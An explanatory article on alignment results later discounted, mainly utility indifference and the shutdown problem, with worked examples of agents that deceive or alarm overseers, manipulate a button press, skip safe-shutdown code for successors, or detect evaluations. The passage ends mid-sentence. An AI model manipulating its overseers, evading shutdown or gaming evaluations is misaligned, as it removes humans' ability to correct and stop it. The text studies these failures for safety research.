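# Alignment results hailed as advances and later discounted

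## What it means to discount an alignment result

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes AI alignment as research that aims to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Definitions differ, and a common one requires a system's goals and values, as well as its behaviour, to match what its developers intended. In practice, research concentrates on behaviour because scientists still know little about what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement from an international meeting of researchers.

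Some alignment results won acclaim and later lost much of it, although their central theorem or measurement still stands. Three examples are utility indifference, a proposal for designing AI agents that do not resist shutdown; contrast-consistent search, a method for finding what a language model believes; and sparse autoencoders, networks that break another network's internal computations into parts that people may be able to read. Their decline is harder to describe than an ordinary error and correction because none of the three turned out to be simply a mistake.

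### Why progress is hard to score

Research on capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, has a short feedback loop. Developers train a model, test it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with alignment, where what matters is whether a powerful system in real use does things its developers would not want. Nobody can safely place such a system where it could do serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers measure stand-ins: how honestly a model answers test questions, what misbehaviour testers can provoke, what signals appear inside the network, and how a technique performs on a weaker and safer model.

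Each stand-in yields a finding, but drawing a conclusion from it about a more capable system takes judgement. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, call that step a "fuzzy" task because it has no clear criteria for success and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment is a "crisp" task. An alignment paper often involves both kinds, so experts may agree that its theorem or accuracy score is correct and still disagree about what it means for alignment.

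The systems that worry researchers most, ones more capable than the people who oversee them, do not yet exist, so a method can pass every available test without having been tried on them. Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that overseeing such systems is hard because the overseer cannot obtain ground truth, an independent check on the right answer. With the models of the time, a person could still read a transcript and see whether something had gone wrong, so Hubinger concluded that the hard version of the problem had not yet arrived. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (early 2026) that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode".

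Tests on present systems can also lack validity, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as how well a measurement measures what it claims to measure. In its example, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 stated that its situation looked like a test. This happened so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also reports that some models can tell testing from deployment, and finds too little evidence to determine whether today's behaviour would scale into a loss of human control.

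That leaves expert opinion, and there is some data on how far experts agree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, score 135 AI-written research proposals, with four researchers scoring each proposal. At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of others 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. After the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs, agreement rose to 68% among judgements they held with strong confidence. It reached 77% on a final set of 92 pairs of proposals with clear differences in score. Finished results with data may be easier to judge than proposals, but these figures still give some reason to treat widespread enthusiasm among researchers as weak evidence.

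### Discounting, refutation and replacement

Discounting a result means lowering one's estimate of how much it helps solve a problem. The result can still be true. An invented example helps distinguish discounting from two other ways a result can lose standing. Suppose a team publishes a lie detector for a chatbot, a program that reads the chatbot's internal computations while it answers 1,000 trivia questions and identifies the false answers with 90% accuracy.

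The detector's result would be refuted if a second team reran the code and found a bug that had scored every blank as a correct call, making the true accuracy 52%. The detector would instead be replaced if the published number was right but a rival team released one that reached 98% on the same questions. The old detector would still work as well as it ever did, for the reasons its makers gave, but people would stop using it.

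The detector's result is discounted when people come to see it as less important, even though its 90% accuracy stands and no better detector has appeared. This can happen because the explanation is called into question. The team said that the detector works by picking up the chatbot's awareness that it is lying, but then a critic gets 89% with a program that only counts words in the question and the answer. The detector may also prove to work on a narrower range of subjects, as when its accuracy drops to 55% on medical questions. Or the result may turn out to have less bearing on the original problem. The team wanted to catch an AI that deceives its developers, but a chatbot that gets a trivia question wrong has usually just made a mistake, and a detector of mistakes could be perfect on every subject without helping to detect deceit.

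Theorems can be discounted in the same ways. A proof that an agent with certain properties will behave safely is still valid if nobody can work out how to build such an agent, but it is then much less relevant to building safe agents than it seemed.

These categories overlap. If the lie-detector paper stated its explanation as fact and the explanation is wrong, critics have refuted a claim in the paper as well as discounted the result. Someone who only needs to check trivia can still use a detector that works for a mundane reason, and may not care what the reason is. The explanation matters far more to anyone who hopes to apply the method to systems whose answers nobody can check, because it would be their main reason for trusting the output.

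Discounting also comes in degrees, which researchers occasionally quantify. In 2023 Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had been keen to apply contrast-consistent search, reported a poll of five members of their team. The five were more than 95% confident that the method was unlikely to help directly with alignment strategies, and about 70% confident of the same for the wider family of similar methods. On the difficulty of extracting a model's knowledge, the team wrote that they had "basically returned to our priors", meaning the estimates they had held before the method appeared. They did not dispute the original paper's accuracy figures.

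### Utility and expected utility

Utility indifference comes out of decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results of an action are uncertain. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable the act makes it:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

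Here A is the act, the sum runs over the outcomes o, P(o | A) is the probability of o if the agent performs A, and U(o) is the utility of o. An expected-utility maximiser picks the act with the highest sum.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whether or not it rains, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

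The sizes of the utilities matter, not only their order. With utilities of 4, 2 and 8 for the same three outcomes, the ranking is unchanged, but taking the umbrella gives 4 and leaving it gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it is now the better choice. Adding the same amount to every outcome never changes a choice, but adding it to only some outcomes can. With the original numbers, a bonus of 1 for leaving the umbrella at home, rain or shine, brings both acts to 5, and the walker has no reason to prefer either. Utility indifference applies this kind of arithmetic to an off switch.

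### Activations, probes and baselines

Contrast-consistent search and sparse autoencoders both analyze a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The network turns its input, such as a sentence, into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones. A large language model produces thousands of activations at each layer for every word or word fragment, and a person can't tell what they mean just by looking at them.

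A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a network's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total into a prediction. Alain and Bengio introduced the technique in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They found that the categories a network was learning to tell apart became easier for a linear probe to separate at each successive layer.

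Suppose a toy network has only two activations, and a probe uses them to predict whether a film review is favourable, with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −2. A review that produces activations of 3 and 1 scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 − 2 = 3. The logistic function, the standard conversion, turns this score into a probability of about 95% that the review is favourable. A review with activations of 1 and 2 scores −2, which converts to about 12%. Training the probe means adjusting the weights and the constant until the predictions fit the examples.

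Suppose this probe classifies 92% of new reviews correctly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, explains that a high score is only evidence that the activations contain information about the property, in a form that a weighted sum can reach. It doesn't show that the network uses that information, since later layers may ignore it. The probe may also be responding to something that merely accompanies the property. If favourable reviews happen to be shorter, a probe that detects length will seem to detect opinion.

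The 92% is also hard to interpret without a baseline, a simpler or untrained method that attempts the same task. If 90% of the reviews are favourable, a program that always answers "favourable" scores 90%, two points below the probe.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses a more demanding baseline. Its probes predict from activations whether a prompt is unsafe. The paper compares them with classifiers of the same type trained only on the visible text, using counts of single words, counts of words and adjacent word pairs, or counts of short character sequences. It also tests prompt length alone. The best of these methods, which used character sequences, became the baseline. A probe that only matches it provides no information beyond what is available from the text. Using the strongest of several simple methods matters because a weak baseline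 would make the probes look better than they are.

Barez and colleagues also recommend the control task that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, in which researchers assign random labels to the inputs and train the same kind of probe on those labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. If the film-review probe scored 92% on real labels and 85% on random ones, its selectivity would be seven points, and most of its apparent success could come from its capacity to fit arbitrary patterns. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses the linear probe itself as one of the baselines for its more elaborate designs, so a baseline need not be a crude method.

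The film-review probe uses supervised learning, which means it learns from examples that people have already labelled as favourable or unfavourable. An unsupervised method receives the same reviews without the labels and looks for structure in them, for instance by sorting them into two groups that differ as much as possible. The groups may be favourable and unfavourable reviews, or long and short ones, because nothing in the procedure guarantees the split the researcher had in mind.

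Alignment researchers have wanted unsupervised methods because they don't depend on human labels. Farquhar and colleagues point out that someone labelling a model's knowledge can easily confuse what they know, what they think the model knows, and what it actually knows. If a model knows more than its labellers, correct labels may not be available.

### Reading the cases

Four questions apply to every case: what the paper showed, what readers took from it, what weakened the result, and what remained. The invented lie detector was 90% accurate on trivia, and readers might have concluded that software can now catch an AI in a lie. A word-counting program and a set of medical questions weakened the result. The detector was still a usable trivia checker, but there was no good explanation of why it worked.

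Authors' claims and readers' enthusiasm need to be judged separately, because a result can fall far short of what people hoped even when everything its authors wrote holds up. When Farquhar and colleagues published their doubts about contrast-consistent search, a commenter promoting the post on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, recalled that people had often described the method as one of the biggest advances of recent years in practical alignment, and knew of dozens who had wanted to start research in that direction. The comment is evidence of how readers saw the result, but only the original paper can settle how much its authors claimed.

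Cases like these cannot show how often alignment results are later discounted, because anyone who looks for discounted results will find some. An author looking for examples could pick the same three whether five or 150 of a field's 200 celebrated results had later shrunk. The count of known cases is also incomplete, because results that nobody has compared with a decent baseline might shrink if someone did. The overall rate may be impossible to determine for now. Bowkis and colleagues argue that at any given moment the body of alignment research could be mostly correct or mostly incorrect, and that researchers may be unable to tell which.

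## Utility indifference: paying an agent not to care about its off switch

An agent that maximises expected utility has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it a goal of surviving. If its goal is to make paperclips, plans that keep it running score higher because they lead to more expected paperclips. Adding a shutdown routine doesn't solve this, because an agent that can edit its own code would score higher by deleting the routine. The shutdown problem is to design a useful agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and doesn't try to prevent or cause the press.

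Utility indifference adds a compensating term to the agent's utility so that it expects the same value whether or not its off switch is pressed. *Utility indifference*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained alignment research, describes it as the first proposed solution to the shutdown problem. The theorem behind it is correct, but the compensation also makes some undesirable actions worthwhile to the agent.

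### The shutdown problem as a three-step model

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem a simple mathematical form. Three of its four authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The fourth, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had invented utility indifference. The paper calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it. Such an agent lets them alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and ensures that any agents it builds are corrigible too. The researchers chose the shutdown button as a small test case, and did not expect anyone to rely on their results to attach one to a real system.

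In the model, the agent takes a first action, a1. The programmers then either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent learns which from an observation, o. It then takes a second action, a2. The agent knows how probable each observation is after each first action, and its utility U(a1, o, a2) depends on the whole sequence. It chooses a2 to maximise U given a1 and o, and it chooses a1 to maximise the expected value of U, allowing for how it will choose a2.

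The programmers supply two utility functions. The normal one, U_N, is their first attempt at writing down what they want. It may be wrong, which is why they want a button. The shutdown one, U_S, scores how well the agent shuts down. The task is to combine the two into a single U that meets five conditions:

1. After a press, U gives the agent an incentive to shut down.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
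3. U gives it no incentive to cause a press, whether with its own hand or through someone else's.
4. U gives it an incentive to build successors and helper agents only so far as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects the agent maximises U_N.

Soares and colleagues reject the seemingly obvious approach of subtracting utility for deceiving the programmers, blocking the button, and so on, because the agent would still gain by influencing the programmers. The penalty would only push it to look for methods that fall outside the written definition of deception. They want an agent with no incentive to influence the programmers in the first place, which made indifference attractive.

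### Why a fixed reward fails

The simplest way to combine the functions is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and to give the agent a fixed reward, c, for shutting down if somebody does. The agent's behavior then depends on the size of c.

Suppose the agent's straightforward first action leads to a U_N of 10 if there is no press, and the chance of a press is 50%. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c, or 5 + 0.5c. The agent could instead put some effort into reassuring the programmers with false reports. This distracts it from its work, so U_N drops to 9, but the chance of a press falls to 10%. The expected utility of deceiving them is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c, or 8.1 + 0.1c. If c is 2, the straightforward action has an expected utility of 6 and the deception 8.3. Deception has the higher expected utility whenever c is below 7.75.

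A large reward creates the opposite problem. The agent might have a third option, alarming the programmers, which also lowers U_N to 9 but raises the chance of a press to 90%. This option is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × c, or 0.9 + 0.9c. If c is 20, the straightforward action is worth 15 and alarming the programmers is worth 18.9. Alarming them is worth more whenever c is above 10.25.

Soares and colleagues prove in general that a low enough shutdown reward makes the agent prefer any given action that makes a press less likely, even if that action scores worse by U_N. A high enough reward does the same for actions that make a press more likely. Setting the reward too high may be the more dangerous mistake. The button exists so that people can stop an agent that is doing harm, so an agent that prefers a press and can't reach the button itself has a reason to do harm.

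In the example, rewards between 7.75 and 10.25 are safe, but this range narrows as the agent loses less utility by manipulating the programmers. If deceiving or alarming them lowers its utility by only 0.1 instead of 1, the safe range is roughly 9.78 to 10.03. For an agent so capable that manipulation lowers its utility by almost nothing, the reward has to be 10, the same as the agent would get by carrying on.

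Programmers are unlikely to know that number when they build the agent, and it will change. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent wins a lottery and suddenly has much more to lose from shutdown. If its prospects rise from 10 to 30 while the reward stays at 10, a press leaves it 20 worse off. If a setback cuts its prospects to 4, a press leaves it 6 better off. The reward therefore has to change with the agent's own expectations, and Armstrong had already worked out how to make it do so.

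### Armstrong's version of 2010

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong 2010), a five-page technical report, begins with an AI of uncertain motives running in a building rigged with explosives. A person stands ready to detonate them at the first sign of defection. A sufficiently intelligent AI that meant to defect would deal with the explosives or the person first. But suppose it valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully. It would then gain nothing by disarming the explosives, and the attempt could go wrong.

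Armstrong also described the scheme, with figures, in *AI indifference through utility manipulation* on the forum LessWrong. Defecting without taking control of the observer fails 1% of the time for reasons unrelated to the explosives, while defecting and taking control fails 2% of the time. An indifferent AI picks the first plan, which leaves the observer free to blow it up.

The programmers can't just set the two values equal by hand, because they don't understand the AI's utility function, u, well enough to say what defection is worth to it. Armstrong got around this by passing the detonation signal through a random event, X, ideally a quantum measurement. Almost always X comes out as 1 and the explosives go off. Very rarely it comes out as 0 and nothing happens. The programmers then replace u with a new function, v. In worlds where X is 0, v equals u. In worlds where X is 1,

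v = u − (average of u when X is 1) + (average of u when X is 0)

The averages cover only worlds that share the same history up to the moment of X. After the adjustment, the two sets of worlds have the same average value, so the AI's decisions before X do not depend on how likely X is to be 1. The programmers can make that probability as close to certainty as they like.

Armstrong's first draft lacked the condition about shared histories, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found the resulting flaw. For example, an AI might face four equally likely worlds. The two in which X is 0 have utilities of 2 and 0, and the two in which X is 1 both have a utility of 0. The averages are 1 and 0, so the draft's rule raises the utility of both X = 1 worlds to 1, which makes the AI indifferent. If the AI then learns something that rules out one world on each side, leaving one with a utility of 2 and one with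 a utility of 1, it is no longer indifferent. The shared-history condition prevents this by comparing only worlds that the AI cannot tell apart before X, so no earlier discovery can separate them.

### The compensation formula

In the three-step model, Soares and colleagues use a variation that drops the random event and works on the button press directly. Without a press, U equals U_N. After a press, U equals U_S plus a correction that depends on the agent's first action:

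f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1]

The first term is the utility the agent would expect from normal operation if it took action a1 and the off switch were not pressed. It compensates the agent for what it loses through shutdown, which removes the reason to prevent a press. The second term is the utility the agent expects under U_S if the switch is pressed. Subtracting it removes the reason to cause a press.

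The proof takes a few lines. Without a press, U is just U_N, so the agent expects

E[U | no press; a1] = E[U_N | no press; a1]

With a press, it expects the shutdown score plus the correction:

E[U | press; a1] = E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1)
= E[U_S | press; a1] + E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1]
= E[U_N | no press; a1]

Both cases have the same value, so the expected utility of a1 is E[U_N | no press; a1], however likely a press is.

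The programmers can calculate the correction f without circularity, even though f depends on how the agent will behave after a press, and that behaviour depends on a utility that includes f. The value of f varies only with the first action, so it is a constant by the time the agent chooses its second. Adding a constant to every option doesn't change which one the agent chooses. After a press, the agent therefore does whatever U_S ranks highest, and the programmers can calculate f from that behaviour.

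In the earlier example, the agent could deceive or alarm its programmers. If U_S awards 3 for shutting down, the straightforward action has a correction of 10 − 3 = 7, so it is worth 10 with or without a press. Deceiving the programmers has a correction of 9 − 3 = 6, so it is worth 9 either way. Alarming them is also worth 9 either way. The agent therefore takes the straightforward action.

This looked like a solution because an agent with this utility function shuts down after a press and, before the press, won't give up any U_N to make a press more or less likely. It also works exactly as hard at its normal task as it would without a button. The method applies to any pair of utility functions, and nobody has to understand U_N to use it.

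Utility indifference also avoids lying to the agent. Armstrong (2015) recalls in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* that people had occasionally suggested making an AI believe nobody would ever press its button. He objected that "nobody will ever press the button" is hard to define in basic terms, and that planting a false belief in a possible superintelligence could have unpredictable effects. Indifference changes the agent's values and leaves its beliefs accurate. But the agent's first action is still the one it would take if it held the false belief, and both of the main failures follow from this.

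### Pressing the button on bad news

The first failure appears in an example from Soares and colleagues. The agent scores 10 under U_N if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and it cannot influence the coin. It can either watch or build a mechanical arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent watches, heads and tails are equally likely in the cases without a press, so watching is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, there is no press only when the coin has landed heads. The chance of heads given no press is then 1, so building the arm is worth 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10, and the agent builds it.

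The agent knows that tails will come up half the time. But after a press, the correction raises its utility to what it would have expected without one, and the arm has ensured that the button goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads. If shutting down scores 0 by U_S, the correction is now 10. The agent therefore gets 10 either way, directly after heads or through the correction after tails and a press.

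This is consistent with the proof. The agent gives up nothing merely to change the probability of a press, but it will give up a great deal to change which outcomes a press goes with. If it can arrange a press in every case except the best one, it values a gamble on a very unlikely good outcome as much as a certain win. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent without access to its button could commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that the programmers would press the button for it. The agent also has an incentive to change the programmers if they would shut it down on seeing an outcome that U_N rates highly. The function therefore fails the second and third conditions, which it had seemed to meet.

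Soares and colleagues thought this failure might be fixable, perhaps by having the agent reason about what its action would cause instead of what it would learn from the button not being pressed.

A commenter had raised much the same objection under *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, using the example of a plan to buy a lottery ticket and arrange to die if it lost. Armstrong replied that his scheme made the agent indifferent only to the quantum event in the detonator. By the time the signal reaches the detonator, the ticket has already lost whether or not the detonator fires, so the agent's compensation is only what it would have if it survived with a losing ticket. The commenter agreed. The coin example therefore counts against the 2015 formula but not the 2010 one, although Soares and colleagues maintain that an agent of Armstrong's kind would still act as if it held incorrect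 beliefs and would accept bad gambles.

### Successors that ignore the button

The other failure concerns the fourth condition, and Soares and colleagues thought it was harder to fix. In their example, an agent about to start a construction project has to write the software for the heavy machinery. It could include code to halt the machines safely after the off switch is pressed, or leave that code out.

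Suppose the careful software scores 100 on U_N, and pressing the off switch would then cause an orderly shutdown that scores 50 on U_S. Leaving out the safe halt saves a little time, which raises the U_N score to 101. But pressing the switch would then leave driverless machines running across a building site, which scores −1,000 on U_S.

| | Careful software | Quick software |
|---|---|---|
| U_N without a press | 100 | 101 |
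| U_S after a press | 50 | −1,000 |
| Correction, f | 100 − 50 = 50 | 101 + 1,000 = 1,101 |
| Total after a press | 100 | 101 |

The quick software scores 1 higher with or without a press. Replacing −1,000 with −1 billion would not change this, since the correction would grow by the same amount. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent prefers the action with the higher U_N, however small the gain in U_N and however large the loss in U_S. The programmers therefore cannot deter the agent by adding a penalty to U_S, because the correction cancels it.

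*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a later explanation of the paper, compares this to a casino game. A player divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which box the player gets. The attendant promises to make the blue box match the red one before the toss. The player should put all $100 in the red box, because anything placed in the blue box is wasted. An indifferent agent treats what it does after someone presses its off switch like the blue box. If it coordinates a fleet of drones, it won't use any resources to make sure they land safely when someone shuts it down.

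The agent isn't hostile to its button and may well keep it if doing so takes no resources, but keeping almost anything takes some. Armstrong acknowledged that an indifferent AI might dismantle the button's machinery if it needed the raw materials, and concluded that indifference would have to be combined with more active measures.

This failure follows from what the method was designed to do. The fifth condition, read strictly, requires the agent to act just like a U_N maximiser until the button is pressed, and a U_N maximiser wouldn't sacrifice anything for an orderly shutdown. The fourth condition requires such sacrifices. Soares and colleagues describe the two conditions as directly opposed and ask how much time and effort an agent should devote to keeping itself stoppable. They add that "as much as it takes" is a poor answer, because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly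 checking that it could still shut down.

They also write that Armstrong's version avoids this failure. Armstrong was less definite in his paper for the same conference. He listed as an open issue that an indifferent agent might not preserve the machinery that updates its values, or might create subagents without it, and suggested that a small tweak might be enough to fix this.

### The minus sign in the offset

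A real agent would act many times, and its prospects would change after each step. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* uses another casino game to show why one calculation at the start isn't enough. A blue box holds $100 if a coin hidden under a cloth shows heads, and nothing if it shows tails. A red box holds $50, the expected value of the blue one. The player gets the blue box unless someone presses a button, which switches it for the red one. At first the player has no reason to care about the button. Once the attendant lifts the cloth, the player wants the button pressed if the coin shows tails and wants to prevent a press if it shows heads.

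So the compensation has to change as news comes in, and Arbital sets out an argument by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, two of the authors of the 2015 paper, that this cannot work either. Arbital's version of the correction is an offset, θ, which the agent adds to U_S:

θ = (the most U_N it can expect) − (the most U_S it can expect)

An agent that looks ahead knows that its θ will change. If it judges the future by its current θ, it has a reason to interfere with its later selves, because they will act on a different θ. If its utility function instead includes the recalculated values from the start, anything that damages its future performance at shutting down also raises the θ it will receive, because U_S appears in θ with a minus sign.

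In the construction example, destroying the agent's ability to shut down lowers its expected U_S from 50 to −1,000, and θ rises by 1,050 to offset this. The agent therefore behaves as if U_N were its whole utility function, so if it can rewrite itself, it has no reason to keep its shutdown code. Arbital draws the general rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

This is the successor problem again, but here the agent acts repeatedly and can modify itself. It shows that the refund did not result from an oversimplified three-step model.

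### What the method takes for granted

Even with a perfect way of combining U_N and U_S, someone would still have to write U_S. Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers already have such a function, but they say in a footnote that this is unrealistic and return to the point near the end of the paper. A program that runs on a single computer and has hardly affected the outside world can shut down by saving its state to disk and cutting the power. It is much less clear what shutting down means for an agent halfway through constructing a building. Dropping control of its machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but if it first has to take down what it has built, parts of it must keep running for hours or days. If it is told to dispose of dangerous materials, it could follow the wording in a way nobody wanted.

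Several readers of *AI indifference through utility manipulation* argued that Armstrong had assumed away the main difficulty, because nobody can adjust a utility function without first finding it inside the AI. One suggested that any real AI would spread the utility calculation across a huge number of inputs and internal computations, leaving no separate piece of code to modify. Armstrong answered that having access to a utility function is much easier than understanding what it will lead to, and that his method needs only the access. That reply is fair for an agent whose programmers wrote its utility function, but it doesn't help with trained systems unless someone can find a utility function in them.

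### What people claimed for it

Armstrong's 2010 report proves that it is possible to make an AI indifferent to one random event without understanding its utility function. The AI only had to ignore the explosives, and Armstrong did not claim to have solved the shutdown problem, in which it must also shut itself down in an orderly way and keep its successors stoppable. He thought a self-improving AI would probably keep the indifference, but called this an assumption that might fail and advised great care. In a later post, *The germ of an idea*, he recalled that the work had seemed to offer "a partial way around" the problem of an AI adapting to its makers' countermeasures.

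The early reception was modest. The LessWrong Wiki's *Utility indifference* listed the idea as a type of defence against an AI becoming unfriendly. *Utility indifference 2010 by FHI researcher*, a short LessWrong post, introduced the report as something the site had not yet linked to.

Armstrong made his boldest statements in 2015, after extending the method from shutdown to any change of goals. When an agent switches from one utility function to another, it loses what it expects to gain under the new function and receives what it would have expected under the old one. Armstrong proved that such an agent pursues its old goal fully until the switch and its new goal fully afterwards, without trying to block or hasten the change. He wrote that "this seems to be the ideal value selecting agent", but in the same passage he called it a partial solution, because the larger task was to make the agent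 end up with values that are good for people. He also noted that the agent would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now, which he considered "a feature of the setup, not a bug", though possibly an undesirable one.

Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, were much less enthusiastic about the method at the same conference. They wrote in their abstract that no proposal had met all of the conditions and that the problem remained "wide-open", and they stated in the body of the paper that utility indifference is not a satisfactory solution. They themselves described the failures involving the coin toss and the heavy machinery in that paper.

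A year later, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presented the result more favourably. The paper analyses a robot that is uncertain about what a person wants. Its discussion of related work credits Soares and colleagues with showing that indifference to shutdown can make an agent corrigible, and with giving "a generic way to augment a given utility function to achieve this property". That discussion does not mention the coin toss or the successors.

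The summary is partly right. The 2015 paper does give a general recipe, and an agent built on it shuts down when the button is pressed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use "corrigible" in a weaker sense, for agents that allow people to switch them off, so their description is defensible by that definition but not by the one in the paper they cite. In their introduction, they are more guarded and say that indifference is the best the earlier work could achieve. The summary's overstatement is small, appears in a section that few people read closely, and falls well short of acclaim. But a reader who knew the 2015 paper only from that passage would think it reported a success.

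According to Arbital, Armstrong's report invented the problem of utility indifference in a crisp form but "did not solve it successfully". MIRI's researchers kept looking for a better solution. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a 2025 post that reproduces online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes workshops with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, where nobody came up with a really good idea.

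## Repairs to utility indifference and the dispute over what they solve

The 2015 formula gives the agent a reason to arrange for a button press after bad luck, as in the coin example, and no reason to build machines that stop when people tell them to. Researchers have since repaired both faults, though usually by making something else worse. Some people now think the field dismissed the method too early, while others think the repairs show how little of the problem the method ever addressed.

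### Treating the button as a cause instead of as news

In the coin example, the agent values an action by E[U_N | no press; a1], so once it has built its arm, it counts an unpressed button as evidence of heads.

A causal counterfactual instead calculates what would follow if something from outside held the button up and left everything else alone, written E[U_N | do(no press); a1]. Holding the button up doesn't affect how the coin lands, so heads and tails remain equally likely. Building the arm is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching, so the agent won't build it if there is any utility penalty for doing so.

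The comments under *Double indifference is better indifference*, a forum post from 2016, contain a harder case. An AI that wants paperclips builds a helper and then goes dormant. The helper will receive between 1 and 10 units of material, each number equally likely, and can make one paperclip from each unit. The helper can also press a button that changes the AI's goal to staples, and it can always make 42 staples. If the helper never presses the button, the expected number of paperclips is 5.5.

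Suppose the AI designs the helper to press whenever it gets five units or fewer. When the helper doesn't press, it has 6 to 10 units and makes 8 paperclips on average. If the compensation for a press raises the AI's payoff to the average without one, the bad cases also count as 8. The AI then values this plan at 8 and prefers it to the honest one.

The post's author replied that the original scheme includes a random event, like the one in Armstrong's 2010 report, that very occasionally blocks the change of goal. The compensation matches what the AI would get if the helper pressed and the change failed. If the helper presses only with five units or fewer, that compensation averages 3 paperclips. The plan is then worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5, so the AI gains nothing from it. The commenter worked through the algebra and agreed that this amounts to a causal counterfactual, because nothing the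 AI does affects the random event. The repair therefore largely restores something the 2015 formula had dropped.

The post itself addressed another loophole. Compensation depends on the agent's own estimates of what each goal would bring, so an agent that foresees a change can gain by changing how it estimates, so that it overrates the old goal and underrates the new one. Double indifference adds a second layer of compensation, which replaces the amounts based on the agent's future estimates with amounts based on its present ones, so the agent gains nothing by skewing the estimates. Ordinary indifference is enough if the agent always expects its later estimates to equal its present ones on average.

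With these repairs, the agent shuts down when the button is pressed, has no reason to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise fully pursues its normal goal. That meets every condition on the 2015 list except the fourth, on successors, which fails because the agent still won't use resources to build helpers that obey the button.

Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, deals with successors too. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, write it as an agent that maximises

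E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

The agent has to plan for both a press and normal operation, and it cannot change the weight of either case. In the construction example, the careful software scores 100 + 50 = 150 and the quick software scores 101 − 1,000 = −899, so the agent includes the safe halt and gives up one unit of normal utility. This meets the fourth condition but not a strict reading of the fifth.

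Carey and Everitt also examined what these methods would do for the person holding the button. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it has three properties. It obeys every request to shut down. It ensures that the person is vigilant, meaning that they request shutdown whenever it would be better for them, given what they know. It is cautious, meaning that shutting it down does no harm on average, so it can't make itself indispensable. They prove that such an agent never leaves the person worse off on average than they would be under a neutral baseline.

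Utility indifference achieves a weak form of this, and only if the agent can still obey no matter what it did earlier. An agent that has built unstoppable machines can't. Causal indifference achieves the full form as long as some obedient course of action exists. Both protect the person only if an agent that is indifferent to the shutdown request leaves them vigilant, and Carey and Everitt give a case where it doesn't. A person wants to shut the agent down half the time, but may fail to ask if the agent has manipulated them. Manipulation also increases expected utility under the agent's normal goal. Either kind of indifferent agent manipulates the person and then obeys every request it gets, but the person doesn't always ask when they want it shut down. The person's expected utility is −1/4, whereas shutting down would have given 0. A chatbot rewarded for keeping people talking could also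 manipulate them this way, even if it were indifferent to being shut down.

### Interruptions that a learner ignores

The versions so far assume an agent with a written utility function. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong applied the idea to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Because these interruptions have become part of the task, trips outside average only 0.5, and the robot may learn to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

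Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

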